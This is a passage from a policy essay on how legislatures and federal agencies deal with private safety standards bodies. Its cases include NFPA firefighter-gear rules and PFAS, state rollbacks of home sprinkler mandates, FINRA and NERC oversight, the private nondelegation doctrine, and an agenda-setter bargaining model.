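Meanwhile, NFPA's committee had drafted a new standard, NFPA 1970, that dropped the test because the barrier sits under the outer shell and never gets 40 hours of direct light. The IAFF supported that draft, but Jim Reidy of the Texas State Association of Fire Fighters wanted a test of some kind. In NFPA's *TIA Log No. 1791* (2024), he proposed shining the light on all three layers sewn together, then taking out the barrier and pressing water against it for a minute. He argued that manufacturers had by then developed three barriers that passed even the old test, so there was no reason to give it up. According to PPE101, NFPA put his milder version into the final standard.

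The new standard, published in autumn 2024, also limits certain PFAS and hundreds of other chemicals. Suppliers must have an independent laboratory check their materials. Stull and Stull, who sit on several NFPA committees, point out that manufacturers can still sell gear that contains PFAS. If the total fluorine in the key materials is no more than 100 parts per million, the manufacturer may say so on the label.

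NFPA maintains that it never required any particular chemical, only a test result, and that nobody had ever proposed text banning PFAS. This is accurate, but a fire department that wanted certified gear in 2021 could not choose a PFAS-free barrier.

In October 2025 the union asked the court to dismiss its remaining claims permanently. The union's president said it had achieved its main objective, while NFPA's president said the evidence exchanged before trial showed the claims "had no basis", according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *IAFF ends firefighter protective gear lawsuit against NFPA after two-year dispute*. No judge ruled on whether the old test was reasonable. The union got less from NFPA than from the states, since manufacturers may still use PTFE in most of the country.

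### Sprinklers in new houses

Home builders, by contrast, objected to a standard they considered too strict. In September 2008 the International Code Council voted to require sprinklers in new one- and two-family houses from 1 January 2011 (International Code Council). The National Association of Home Builders lost its final appeal in December. By 23 January 2009 legislators in Arizona and North Dakota were considering bills against the requirement, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Home Sprinkler Battle Continues* (2009). Builder's *Several States Weighing Laws to Block Mandated Sprinkler Codes* later reported such bills in at least 11 states, many of which showed signs of involvement by local builders' associations.

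A state that adopted the council's model code could leave out the sprinkler requirement. Journal of Light Construction's *State Legislators Deal Blow to Residential-Sprinkler Codes* reported that legislatures in Iowa and New Hampshire removed the requirement after building officials had adopted it. Arizona Legislature's *Mandated fire sprinklers in certain residences prohibited* stopped cities from requiring sprinklers but exempted ordinances passed before 31 December 2009, including Scottsdale's, which has been in force since 1986.

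*Fire Sprinkler Mandates* (2019), from the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), lists 46 states that had removed the sprinkler requirement for one- and two-family houses and two that had limited it by a house's size or height. Only California, Maryland and the District of Columbia kept it in full. NAHB found that 20 of the 46 states let towns decide for themselves. *The Conflict Over Residential Fire Sprinkler Requirements, Part 2*, from QRFS, a company that sells sprinkler parts, puts that number at 19, with 29 states barring local requirements.

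The builders' main argument was cost, but their allies used inconsistent figures. The Alaska State Legislature's *Sponsor Statement for SB 129*, written for a bill to ban sprinkler requirements in that state, put the price at $3 to $5 a square foot, or $7,200 to $12,000 for a 2,400-square-foot house. It also cited an NAHB estimate of $3,000 for an average system, which at $3 a square foot would cover only 1,000 square feet. In a later dispute over townhouses in Tennessee, builders put the cost at $5,000 to $15,000 a home (Pro Builder). NFPA's research foundation had estimated $1.61 a square foot in 2008, or about $3,900 for the 2,400-square-foot house.

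Opponents also warned about frozen pipes, accidental discharge and a lack of water in some areas, according to *Residential Sprinklers Required in the International Residential Code*, from SFPE, a society of fire engineers.

NFPA used fire department reports to calculate that the death rate per fire was around 80% lower in homes with sprinklers. Builders answered that more than 99% of people survive a fire in a home with working smoke alarms. That figure is not very informative, because most reported fires are small. American fire departments attend roughly 350,000 home fires a year, and about 2,500 people die in them, which is 0.7 deaths per 100 fires across all homes, with or without alarms. Some of the difference NFPA found probably has causes other than sprinklers, because homes with sprinklers tend to be newer and many are flats. The builders had a better argument that a rule for new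 houses does nothing for people in old ones, where the danger is greater.

### What moved legislators

Both campaigns relied on groups with members all over the country, so firefighters' unions and builders' associations could send someone local to talk to almost any state legislator. Each side could also state its case in one sentence. Firefighters said the clothing meant to protect them was giving them cancer, and builders said the government was about to add thousands of dollars to the price of a house.

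Firefighters could point to colleagues who had died of cancer, and Illinois named its law after one of them, Pete Bendinelli, a deputy fire chief who had died that year. When the governor of Massachusetts signed her state's ban, she called the chemicals a silent killer, according to ABC News' *Massachusetts governor signs law phasing out toxic PFAS in firefighters' gear*. The union reported that occupational cancer accounted for 348 of the 469 names added to its memorial in 2022. That number is a good reason to worry about cancer among firefighters, but it cannot show how many cases came from their gear, because they also breathe smoke.

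The cost of sprinklers was easier to see than the benefit. Everyone who buys a new house pays for the pipes, while the families that sprinklers will save years from now can't testify because they don't know who they are. The cost of replacing gear falls on fire department budgets, which few voters read. This probably explains much of why legislators added protection in the case of gear and removed it in the case of sprinklers, since neither decision followed from a careful comparison of deaths and dollars.

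### What legislators could not test or keep up to date

Legislatures don't have laboratories, and they usually write rules that can be stated without laboratory work. The Massachusetts act bans "intentionally-added" PFAS and defines PFAS as chemicals with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom, but it gives no test method or maximum amount. Stull and Stull explain that testing would be difficult because there are more than 10,000 such chemicals, laboratories have reference standards for about 100, and measuring total fluorine can also pick up harmless compounds. The ban therefore depends largely on what a manufacturer knows, or should know, about its own materials.

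Legislators also cannot easily check whether a replacement will be ready in time. The Illinois Fire Chiefs Association opposed the 2027 date for the state's ban on PFAS in firefighter gear because tests of PFAS-free gear had been limited and departments might not be able to buy any (WAND). Critics also worried that tight deadlines would favour large manufacturers that had started early (Washington Examiner, *IL bans PFAS in firefighter gear by 2027, raising safety, market questions*, 2025).

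San Francisco's experience suggests that a well-funded department can manage the switch to non-PFAS gear. The city banned PFAS gear in May 2024 with a deadline of June 2026. The new gear's barrier went on sale five months after the ban passed, and the gear met the 2018 edition of NFPA's standard, including the old light test. Milliken & Company, the fabric's maker, reports in *San Francisco Fire Department Becomes Largest in U.S. to Adopt Non-PFAS Turnout* (2025) that fifty firefighters wore the gear for 90 days and that the department ordered 1,100 sets with the help of a $2.35 million federal grant. A small-town volunteer department could not have run that trial.

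Bans on firefighting foam that contains PFAS have gone less smoothly. In northern New Jersey, crews fought a five-alarm fire at a tyre shop with four flats above it. The local chief said the state had taken his foam away and he had no replacement. An ABC News investigation found that newer foams cost more, take longer to put out fuel fires and require special training, and that some departments have neither enough foam nor the training (WSB Radio's *Many fire departments face challenges with new, safer firefighting foams*). The US Defense Department has postponed its switch by at least a year.

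Statutes also become outdated. Standards bodies revise the building codes every three years, but a law stays the same until enough legislators vote to amend it. Arizona's ban on local sprinkler rules would stay in place even if the price of a sprinkler system halved.

California partly solved this problem by leaving the technical work to an agency. Under its 2025 law, the state's occupational safety board uses NFPA 1970 as a minimum and considers whether research justifies going further (California Department of Industrial Relations (2025)). The board can revise its rules without a new statute. But the legislature still gave an engineering opinion in the findings of California Legislature's *AB 1181*, which call NFPA's flame test "overly burdensome".

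### Accountability and organisation

People who defend legislative override can point out that nobody elected NFPA's committee, which rejected a change that almost every public comment supported. State legislators vote in public, voters can remove them, and a later legislature can repeal what they passed. The sprinkler dispute offers similar support, because most of the officials who voted for the requirement in 2008 worked for governments outside Iowa and home buyers there could not hold them to account.

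The evidence on sprinklers was much the same in September 2008 as when the state bills appeared a few months later, but different people were deciding. Public officials had the final vote at the International Code Council, where the fire service did well, while builders had more influence in state capitals. The 179 favourable comments out of 182 on protective clothing do not measure public opinion, since hardly anyone outside the industry and the fire service knew that NFPA was asking for comments.

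Accountability is a good defence of a state's right to leave a requirement out of its own code, but a much weaker defence of forbidding towns to adopt one, because a ban takes the decision away from voters who might want sprinklers and would pay for them. In Alaska, Senate Bill 129 would have banned local sprinkler requirements outright, while the alternative in Alaska State Legislature's *Sponsor Statement CSHB 202 (Version R), Residential Sprinkler Systems* would have let towns keep the power to adopt them if they held a fuller public process first.

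## Private rule-writers under a supervising agency

State legislators usually step in after a private body has written its rule. In a few industries, Congress has instead had a private body draft rules that a federal agency can stop or change. Lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organisation, or SRO. American SROs cover stockbrokers, futures traders, the electricity grid and thoroughbred racing. Unlike ASTM, which can publish a limit but cannot make anyone follow it, an SRO can investigate a company, fine it and sometimes shut it out of the industry.

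### From draft rule to federal court

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to join, so expulsion ends its business. Members' fees pay for FINRA's staff.

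FINRA's staff and committees draft a rule, the board approves it, and FINRA files the text with the SEC. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets the timetable for the SEC's review. The SEC publishes a notice and takes written comments from anyone. Within 45 days of the notice, it must approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings on whether to reject it, and it can extend that deadline by another 45 days. Proceedings can last until 240 days after the notice. If the SEC misses its deadlines, the law treats the rule as approved.

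The SEC must approve any proposed FINRA rule that is consistent with the securities laws, so its commissioners cannot reject a proposal merely because they would prefer a different rule. Fee changes and interpretations of existing rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. An interpretation can do as much damage as a rule. For example, ASME's letter about boiler cutoffs hurt Hydrolevel's business.

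FINRA's examiners check whether firms comply. If its staff bring a case, a hearing panel decides it, and the firm can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal appeals court. An appeal to the SEC suspends a fine until the SEC decides, but under FINRA's rules it does not suspend an expulsion.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the high-voltage grid. These were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress authorized mandatory standards in 2005, and the following year the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, certified NERC to write them. Every user, owner and operator of the bulk grid must comply, whether or not it belongs to NERC. Electricity customers ultimately pay for NERC's work, because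 federal law requires it to spread its charges among end users.

A NERC standard normally needs about two-thirds support in an industry ballot. It then goes to NERC's board, which must be independent of the companies, and then to FERC. NERC can fine a company that breaks a standard, but the fine cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC reports it to FERC. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for review, and a federal court can hear an appeal of FERC's decision.

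### Powers to approve, return or rewrite

| | FINRA, under the SEC | NERC, under FERC |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a new rule | Consistent with the securities laws | Just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest |
| If the agency does nothing | The rule takes effect | The rule does not take effect |
| Can the agency order a rule on a subject? | It can write one itself | Yes |
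| Can the agency change the text? | Yes | No, it can only send the text back |
| Can the agency punish firms directly? | Yes | Yes |

The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules but rarely does, according to Thomas (2026). That paper, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, is one of several plans to copy the FINRA model for AI companies. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, though not to its views on competition. FERC returns any standard it disapproves to NERC with reasons.

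The law lets FERC take "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to enforce an order, so Thomas slightly overstates the problem in writing that FERC cannot impose consequences when NERC's response to an order is inadequate. But punishing NERC would not produce a standard. If FERC sends back a weak draft, power companies stay under the old rules, or none, until NERC submits a better one. FERC therefore has good reason to approve the weak draft and order improvements at the same time, as it did with the cold-weather rules.

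### The cold-weather standards

In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants across Texas and neighbouring states, and grid operators cut off customers to prevent an uncontrolled collapse. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025). Investigators from FERC, NERC and its regional bodies found that frozen generating equipment was the main cause.

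After a similar event in 2011, FERC and NERC staff had told plant owners to prepare for winter. Staff found the same failure to prepare after another event in 2018. FERC noted in its February 2023 order that even then, a third of the owners and operators surveyed had made no provision for winter.

NERC was already working on a modest response to the 2018 event. In June 2021 it filed a standard requiring owners to have a cold-weather plan for each plant, and FERC approved it in August. But a plan alone doesn't keep valves from freezing, and in November the investigators recommended tougher standards.

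NERC filed a standard, EOP-012-1, in October 2022. It requires each owner to calculate an extreme cold temperature for its plant. Only the coldest 0.2% of local winter hours since 2000 have reached that temperature, or about four hours a winter. New plants would have to be able to run at it for twelve hours, and existing plants for one.

FERC approved the standard on 16 February 2023 but criticised its "undefined terms, broad limitations, exceptions and exemptions, and prolonged compliance periods". It ordered NERC to correct several weaknesses within twelve months:

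- One hour was too short a test for existing plants.
- Owners could excuse themselves by declaring a technical, commercial or operational constraint, and nobody had to check the declaration.
- Owners had no deadline for finishing repairs.
- Existing plants had five years before they needed to comply, although the industry had known about the problem since 2011.

The industry voted down a revision later that year. In December the chair of NERC's board warned that the board would use a special rule to act without the industry's approval if the next ballot failed (Utility Dive, 2023). NERC filed a second version on 16 February 2024, the last day allowed.

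FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* approved the standard on 27 June 2024 and required further changes within nine months. The standard still let generator owners claim exemptions by citing "unreasonable cost" or "good business practices", and FERC wanted terms that an auditor could check. It also told NERC to confirm every exemption and shorten the deadlines for repairs.

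The third version won only 44.54% in its latest industry ballot, against the 67% it needed (NERC (2025)). This time the board used its special rule. In January 2025 it took the standard out of balloting and ordered a new draft, with 45 days for public comment. FERC approved the resulting standard on 18 September and brought it into force on 1 October, shortening the notice NERC had proposed so that the standard would apply that winter.

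The second version took effect on 1 October 2024, more than three and a half years after the blackouts, but it gave existing plants another year before they had to be able to run at their extreme temperature. FERC reviewed the three versions for a total of about 13 months. Most of the remaining time went on the investigation, drafting and ballots.

Under the third version, an owner who needs new protective equipment has up to four years to install it after drawing up a repair plan, so some plants may lawfully go without it until late 2029 or later. If a plant fails in the cold, its owner must fix it before the following December.

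FERC also kept exemptions for owners who say that the cost of complying would force an old plant to close early or stop a new one from being finished. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, had asked FERC to remove them, arguing that NERC's reviewers could not judge such claims objectively. FERC reasoned that the industry would gain more from a settled standard than from further changes, but it ordered NERC to report every two years until October 2034 on the number of exemptions and the reasons for them.

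### The private nondelegation doctrine

A company that NERC or FINRA fines can object that no public official wrote the rule it broke. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government may not give its power to private parties without supervising how they use it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two coal cases. In one, Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made wages and hours negotiated by the largest producers and their miners binding on smaller competitors. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

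Congress then passed a new coal law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Court upheld this arrangement in Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

Litigation over Amtrak, the national passenger railway, raised the question of which bodies count as private. A 2008 law had Amtrak and a federal agency jointly set punctuality standards that affected the freight railways whose tracks Amtrak uses. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that Amtrak was private and that the agency did not control it, since neither could act without the other unless an arbitrator stepped in. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counted as governmental for this purpose, because the government had created it, controlled its board and supervised its budget. When the case returned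 to the D.C. Circuit, the court objected instead that Amtrak was regulating companies with which it competed for track. In 2018 it resolved the problem by removing the arbitrator, which left the agency free to refuse Amtrak's proposals, and let the rest of the scheme stand.

The Supreme Court was more lenient toward agencies in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). A private non-profit company estimates how much telephone carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises service, and the FCC sets the final charge. Opponents said the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court said it was enough that the estimates "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

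NERC's standards fit that test well because none takes effect until FERC approves it. FINRA's fit less neatly because the SEC can approve a rule by staying silent, but the SEC can rewrite any FINRA rule later. Thomas notes that some courts have indicated that an agency must have this power. If the Supreme Court ever required it, Congress would have to give FERC more authority over NERC.

Judges disagree more about enforcement. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a broker, through an expedited procedure. Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* reports that a trial judge saw no problem, because the SEC can review all FINRA's decisions. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that Alpine was likely to win on one point, and barred FINRA from enforcing an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it. The court reasoned that an expelled firm has to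 close its trading business and that a later victory at the SEC cannot undo this, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The order was narrow, and FINRA could continue with its other cases. Even so, one commentator quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *DC Circuit Ruling Deals Blow to FINRA's Disciplinary Authority* (2024) said the decision put "a giant target on FINRA's back".

In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety in horse racing, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC could not overrule the authority's policy choices. Congress then let the FTC repeal, add to or change the authority's rules. In 2024 the court accepted the new rule-writing arrangement but not the authority's enforcement powers. The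 Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider in light of Consumers' Research, and on 11 June 2026 it reached essentially the same conclusion (Thornton, 2026, *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions*).

The Fifth Circuit objected that the authority could investigate, fine and sue without the FTC's permission. The authority's penalties took effect immediately unless an official suspended them, and a trainer facing investigation might settle before the FTC ever saw the case. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, had upheld the law in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC could review every sanction and could write a rule requiring the authority to ask permission before bringing a case.

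An agency's safest power is therefore to approve rules before they take effect, though courts have also accepted the power to rewrite them afterwards. The Sixth Circuit accepts agency review of penalties after they are imposed, but the D.C. Circuit has rejected this for expulsions, and the Fifth Circuit considers it inadequate for the racing authority. A Texas power company could try using the Fifth Circuit's reasoning to challenge NERC, which opens investigations without asking FERC. NERC would have a better defence than the racing authority, because its fines don't take effect for a month and FERC can enforce the standards itself.

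The federal government has asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's 2026 decision, and the request was still pending on 8 September, according to the Congressional Research Service. After the Fifth Circuit's 2024 decision, the Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* had urged the justices to consider the further objection that the authority's directors are federal officers, whom the president, a department head or a court would have to appoint. That argument could also apply to FINRA's governors and NERC's trustees.

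On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court struck down laws protecting the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. Those heads include the commissioners of the SEC, FERC and the FTC, which supervise private rule-writers. Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, raises the possibility that agencies Congress meant to be independent are no longer lawful. If a court agreed, an SRO could lose the supervisor on which its own legality depends. More immediately, a president can change what an agency approves by replacing its commissioners. Thomas argues that this makes a private board more valuable, because the president cannot dismiss its members.

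### Evidence on performance and capture

FINRA's board had 12 public governors and 10 from the industry in July 2026, according to Thomas. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. The public majority is a safeguard against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Counting seats would not reveal "composition drift", a concern that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The term means that public governors' own interests can shift until the board neglects the public's.

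*A FINRA for AI* (Kahn 2026) collects complaints about FINRA's enforcement. Senator Elizabeth Warren says FINRA favours the brokers who fund it over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA's largest fine up to 2021 was $57 million, against Robinhood, a trading app whose parent company took in about $1.8 billion that year.

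FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA did not use the label in the first year, and identified at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes and worked only from public records, so its list is open to challenge. Bennett's criticism carries more weight because he ran the department he criticised.

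Defenders of the model emphasise that an SRO can pay market salaries and draw on people who know the business. Thomas concedes that Congress could give a public agency the same freedom over pay and hiring, but says it never has. He also expects members to want their rivals policed, a motive that works best when firms face different compliance costs. The limits on the SEC's review also make rulemaking faster. The SEC decides on a proposed rule within eight months of receiving it, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission spent more than two decades on table saws without issuing a rule.

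The cold-weather standards are poor evidence that this arrangement is fast, and they show industry capture of the drafting. The companies that would have to pay for heaters and insulation voted on the rules requiring them, and repeatedly withheld the support needed for approval. FERC's orders produced most of the tightening, and NERC's independent board had to bypass the voters to finish the standards. A public agency would have faced the industry's objections too, without needing its votes.

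It is harder to tell whether the standards have kept plants running. NERC said in January 2025 that better preparation had helped avoid large losses of power in more recent storms, but it gave no figures, and storms differ in temperature, wind and length. Its review in November 2023 still found frozen instruments, iced turbine blades and faulty pipe heating. FERC should have better evidence once NERC starts reporting how many owners claim exemptions and how much generating capacity the exemptions cover.

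## When a private body can block public action

FERC cannot write a grid standard itself, so the power companies that vote on NERC's drafts can hold up a federal rule. This is a de facto veto, the practical ability of a body to stop, delay or weaken a public rule that it has no legal right to refuse.

American courts do little to stop private bodies from blocking public action. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, an official who signs whatever a committee sends still counts as having made the final decision.

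### Five powers that people call a veto

A committee's refusal to adopt a standard blocks public action only if the government has tied its own rule to the committee's text, or if buyers insist on the committee's certificate. Fire departments that insisted on certified gear gave NFPA's committee that power over the light test.

A private body can also control officials' options because it writes the text, which they usually adopt or reject whole, although they have the legal power to edit it. Mendelson (2017), in *Supervising Outsourcing*, reported finding only 18 federal rules, out of thousands, in which an agency had modified the private standard it adopted. She concedes that agencies may leave standards unedited because they are good, and may leave no public record of the ones they reject. But she adds that agencies may also avoid editing because they must explain a government standard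 to the budget office, or because they fear critics will call an edited text a needless duplicate.

A committee can delay a rule without a vote by repeatedly redrafting its standard, and a trade group can do so by asking for time to see whether its latest revision works. Either can outlast the officials who wanted the rule. The CPSC supported the table saw proposal in 2006 and 2017 but not in 2025.

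A private body that alone has the expertise to write a standard can hold power over public action even when nobody disagrees about safety. In early 2012 Congress ordered the federal pipeline safety agency to make the private standards in its rules free to read online. The agency negotiated with the publishers for more than a year and a half, but ASME would not agree to free access for several sections of its boiler code. After decades of using ASME's text, the agency had neither the experts nor the money to replace it. Congress relaxed the requirement in 2013 (Bremer 2015, *A Multidimensional Problem*). Mendelson doubts that an agency unable to write a replacement knew enough to review the original.

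A private body can adopt a weak standard that makes a stronger public rule harder to issue. The CPSC, for example, is legally required to rely on a private standard if it is adequate. A private standard can also affect how an agency estimates the costs of a rule. In June 2015 the federal bureau that regulates offshore drilling proposed to adopt the American Petroleum Institute's standard for cranes on drilling platforms. The bureau assumed that companies already followed the standard and expected no new costs, so it published the proposal without an economic analysis or White House review. Mendelson writes that this let the bureau avoid having to consider whether a stricter rule would do more good.

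### A model of take-it-or-leave-it offers

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a proposer's power in local referendums on public spending. A school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget makes a proposal, and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, the district gets whatever the law prescribes, which may be last year's budget or nothing at all. Most residents might prefer a moderate budget, but nobody will put one to a vote, so they will approve one they consider too large if the alternative is a closed school. Romer and Rosenthal note that this threat is greater when the legal fallback is worse.

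Residents can therefore be better off if the superintendent may spend a modest amount without asking them, because the alternative to his proposal is no longer a budget of zero. The two economists proposed a test in Oregon, where the amount a school district could spend without a vote depended on what it had spent in 1916. If they were right, districts that spent heavily in 1916 should have had smaller budgets in the 1970s than other districts, other things being equal.

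In a safety dispute, the standards body is in the superintendent's position and the government is in the residents'. Suppose a government wants a rule of strictness 10 but will get 2 if there is no standard. Because 2 is 8 points from what it wants, it will accept anything from 2 to 18, assuming it says yes when indifferent. A body that prefers 3 can therefore offer 3 and get it.

Now suppose the government can write its own rule, but only at strictness 8 and with a loss of 1 point for writing it. That rule would also be 2 points from its goal, for a total loss of 3, so the government accepts only offers from 7 to 13. If the body offered 3, the government would refuse and write its own rule at 8, so the body does better by offering 7. The government's ability to write a rule raises the strictness by 4 points, even though it never has to write one.

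In general, if the fallback has strictness f and costs c, the government accepts any strictness x for which

|x − 10| ≤ |f − 10| + c

Changing the fallback changes the body's best offer:

| What the government can do without the body | Its loss | What it accepts | What the body offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so strictness stays at 2 | 8 | 2 to 18 | 3 |
| Write a rule at 8, at a cost of 5 | 7 | 3 to 17 | 3 |
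| Write a rule at 8, at a cost of 1, with an even chance that a court cancels it | 6 on average | 4 to 16 | 4 |
| Write a rule at 8, at a cost of 1 | 3 | 7 to 13 | 7 |
| Edit the body's text freely | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The private body's veto is stronger when the government's fallback is worse. A legal power to write a rule gives the government no leverage if using it costs too much, as the second row shows. Even when a rule would cost little, the risk of losing in court removes most of the leverage it would give.

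Private bodies seem to tighten their standards more readily when a public rule is a serious threat. The window blind makers' trade association offered to ban free-hanging cords on custom blinds in the same month that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed a rule for them. The threat of a public rule was much weaker for table saws, and UL never required them to detect skin.

The model also covers a body that is too strict. A government with a fallback of 2 would accept 16 from a body that prefers 16. State legislatures did not have to accept the sprinkler requirement because they could delete it and keep the rest of the model code. Their situation is close to the last row of the table.

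### Where the model fails

Romer and Rosenthal's model assumes a single vote and complete certainty, so the proposer knows exactly what the other side will accept. In *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process.

In a safety dispute, the two sides often don't know how strict a proposed standard is, because it has hundreds of clauses and no single strictness score. The committee usually understands the tests better than the agency does, so the agency may accept a standard that is weaker than it believes and may not find out afterwards. In 2015 federal investigators traced a salmonella outbreak to cucumbers imported from Mexico. Mendelson reports that research could not establish whether accredited private inspectors had checked them. A standards body can also misjudge what the government will accept, offer too little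 and provoke a public rule that it could have avoided.

The result also changes when the two sides deal repeatedly. Romer and Rosenthal extended their model to a series of elections in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979). In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model a proposer who makes a series of proposals, with the result of each vote becoming the fallback for the next. In their model she always gets her favourite outcome, whatever the original fallback was. This works against a group whose members want different things, because she can win over a different majority each time. An agency with one head, or a commission with a stable majority, is harder to exploit in this way than a legislature.

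In the original model, the law sets the fallback and the proposer can't change it. Standards bodies do affect the fallback, even without meaning to. Mendelson warns that an agency that repeatedly relies on outside drafters may shed its own experts, so each standard it accepts can make it less able to refuse the next. A trade group can also weaken the fallback by revising its standard during a rulemaking.

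The model also gives the body a single preference, but members disagree. In *Setting Safety Standards* (1990), the political scientist Cheit compared public and private rules for the same hazards and found some unexpected advocates of strictness. Insurers pressed UL to tighten its requirements for metal chimneys. Gas utilities often argued for extra safety features on appliances, because their employees had to face people injured by the appliances. An airline's representative on NFPA's aviation committees took positions that his superiors sometimes opposed. Staff at the American Gas Association's laboratories wanted to ban a kind of gas space heater that the association defended. In cases like these, the body's offer depends on who attends meetings and who drafts the standard, as well as on what the government would do.

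Cheit's four cases are also a rough test of whether the threat of a public rule makes a private body offer more. In two of them it did. UL changed its warning labels for woodstoves to placate the CPSC, and the committee on gas space heaters strengthened many of its requirements, although it would not add an inexpensive sensor that detects low oxygen in a room. The commission still went ahead with its own rules, without clearly recognising the improvements. In the other two cases the threat had almost no effect. Several members of NFPA's aviation committee knew almost nothing about the Federal Aviation Administration's proposed rule on the same subject. Members of its committee on grain elevators knew all about OSHA's proposed rule but did little to forestall it, and their standard barely dealt with grain dust, which can explode.

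### What scholars disagree about

In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), which summarises their book, political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli describe private rule-making as politics conducted in technical language. In many fields, a single organisation makes the rules for the whole world with hardly any competition. Together, ISO and the IEC write 85% of international product standards. Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms, conducted over 200 interviews, and concluded that a country's economic weight does not explain who wins. Countries do better if their firms hear about a project early and agree on a position. European interests therefore tend to prevail on product standards, where national and regional bodies are well organised for this, and American interests on financial reporting. If they are right, a country's industry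 may already have lost the decisive argument over a standard before its government considers whether to accept it.

When one private body dominates, a government also has no rival standard to adopt. A rival standard would give it a better fallback. Bremer notes in *American and European Perspectives on Private Standards in Public Law* that the United States and the European Union often regulate the same goods with different technical standards, so one government could sometimes borrow the other's.

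Mendelson's main concern is public accountability. *Private Control over Access to Public Law* (2014) argues that firms aren't the only ones who need to read the rules they must comply with. Consumers and people who live near gas pipelines need to read the rules that protect them, or they can't tell an agency or a member of Congress what is wrong with a rule. Restricting access strengthens the private body's control over the agenda, because hardly anyone outside the industry can suggest a different text.

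Bremer, who was research chief of a federal advisory body on administrative procedure, defends the existing system. She estimates that federal rules incorporate only 2–4% of private standards and notes that the country has more than 600 private standards developers. She argues that governments should cooperate with these developers because the best standard available is often a private one, and because agencies that use private standards get rules that fit with the rest of industry practice. She cites the pipeline episode, in which Congress issued an ultimatum and had to retreat, while developers voluntarily put about 66% of the agency's incorporated standards online for free. Mendelson's reply in The Regulatory Review, *Public Access to the Law Must Be Taken More Seriously*, questions how well voluntary access works. She could not find the CPSC's newly adopted standard for infant slings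 in the publisher's free reading room, although the publisher was selling it for $51.60.

The two agree that the pipeline agency could not replace ASME's code. Bremer is probably right that this made an ultimatum unwise. But it also left the agency with no alternative if negotiations failed, so their cooperation does not show that the public got a good deal.

In *The Private Role in Public Governance*, Freeman (2000) describes governing as negotiation. She questions the sharp line lawyers draw between public and private actors, since both negotiate over how to make and enforce rules. Her description fits most disputes over standards better than the idea of a private body giving orders to a government, but it leaves open which side has more bargaining power.

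The European Commission has worked to strengthen its influence over private standards bodies. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* examines how it steers the bodies that write AI standards, though many of the Commission's methods apply to other subjects. The Commission drafts requests for standards, decides whether to cite the finished ones, helps to fund the bodies and can threaten to change the law that recognises them. In 2022 it complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing all stakeholders. By December the EU had responded with a rule that only national standards bodies decide on requested standards, and ETSI changed its own rules.

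These methods have limits. Once a body accepts a request, the Commission formally has no say over the standard's content. About four-fifths of CEN and CENELEC's standards have nothing to do with EU legislation, so both bodies could carry on without the Commission, but the Commission would still need somebody to draft standards. Hennessy and Mügge also warn that heavy interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards. Their ten interviews were off the record, and they say it is hard to verify how officials behave in committee meetings.

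### Nine disputes compared

These are well-documented disputes over safety standards for older industries:

| Dispute | What somebody blocked | Who could override | Did they? | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table saws | A rule requiring saws to detect skin | CPSC | No, it withdrew its proposal | 22 years |
| Window blinds | Stricter rules for cords on custom blinds | CPSC | Yes, but a court struck down the rule | 10 years |
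| Radio exposure | A fresh look at the 1996 limits | FCC | No | 13 years so far |
| Model energy code | Required wiring for electric appliances and cars | States and cities | Each must decide separately | Over 4 years to the final ruling |
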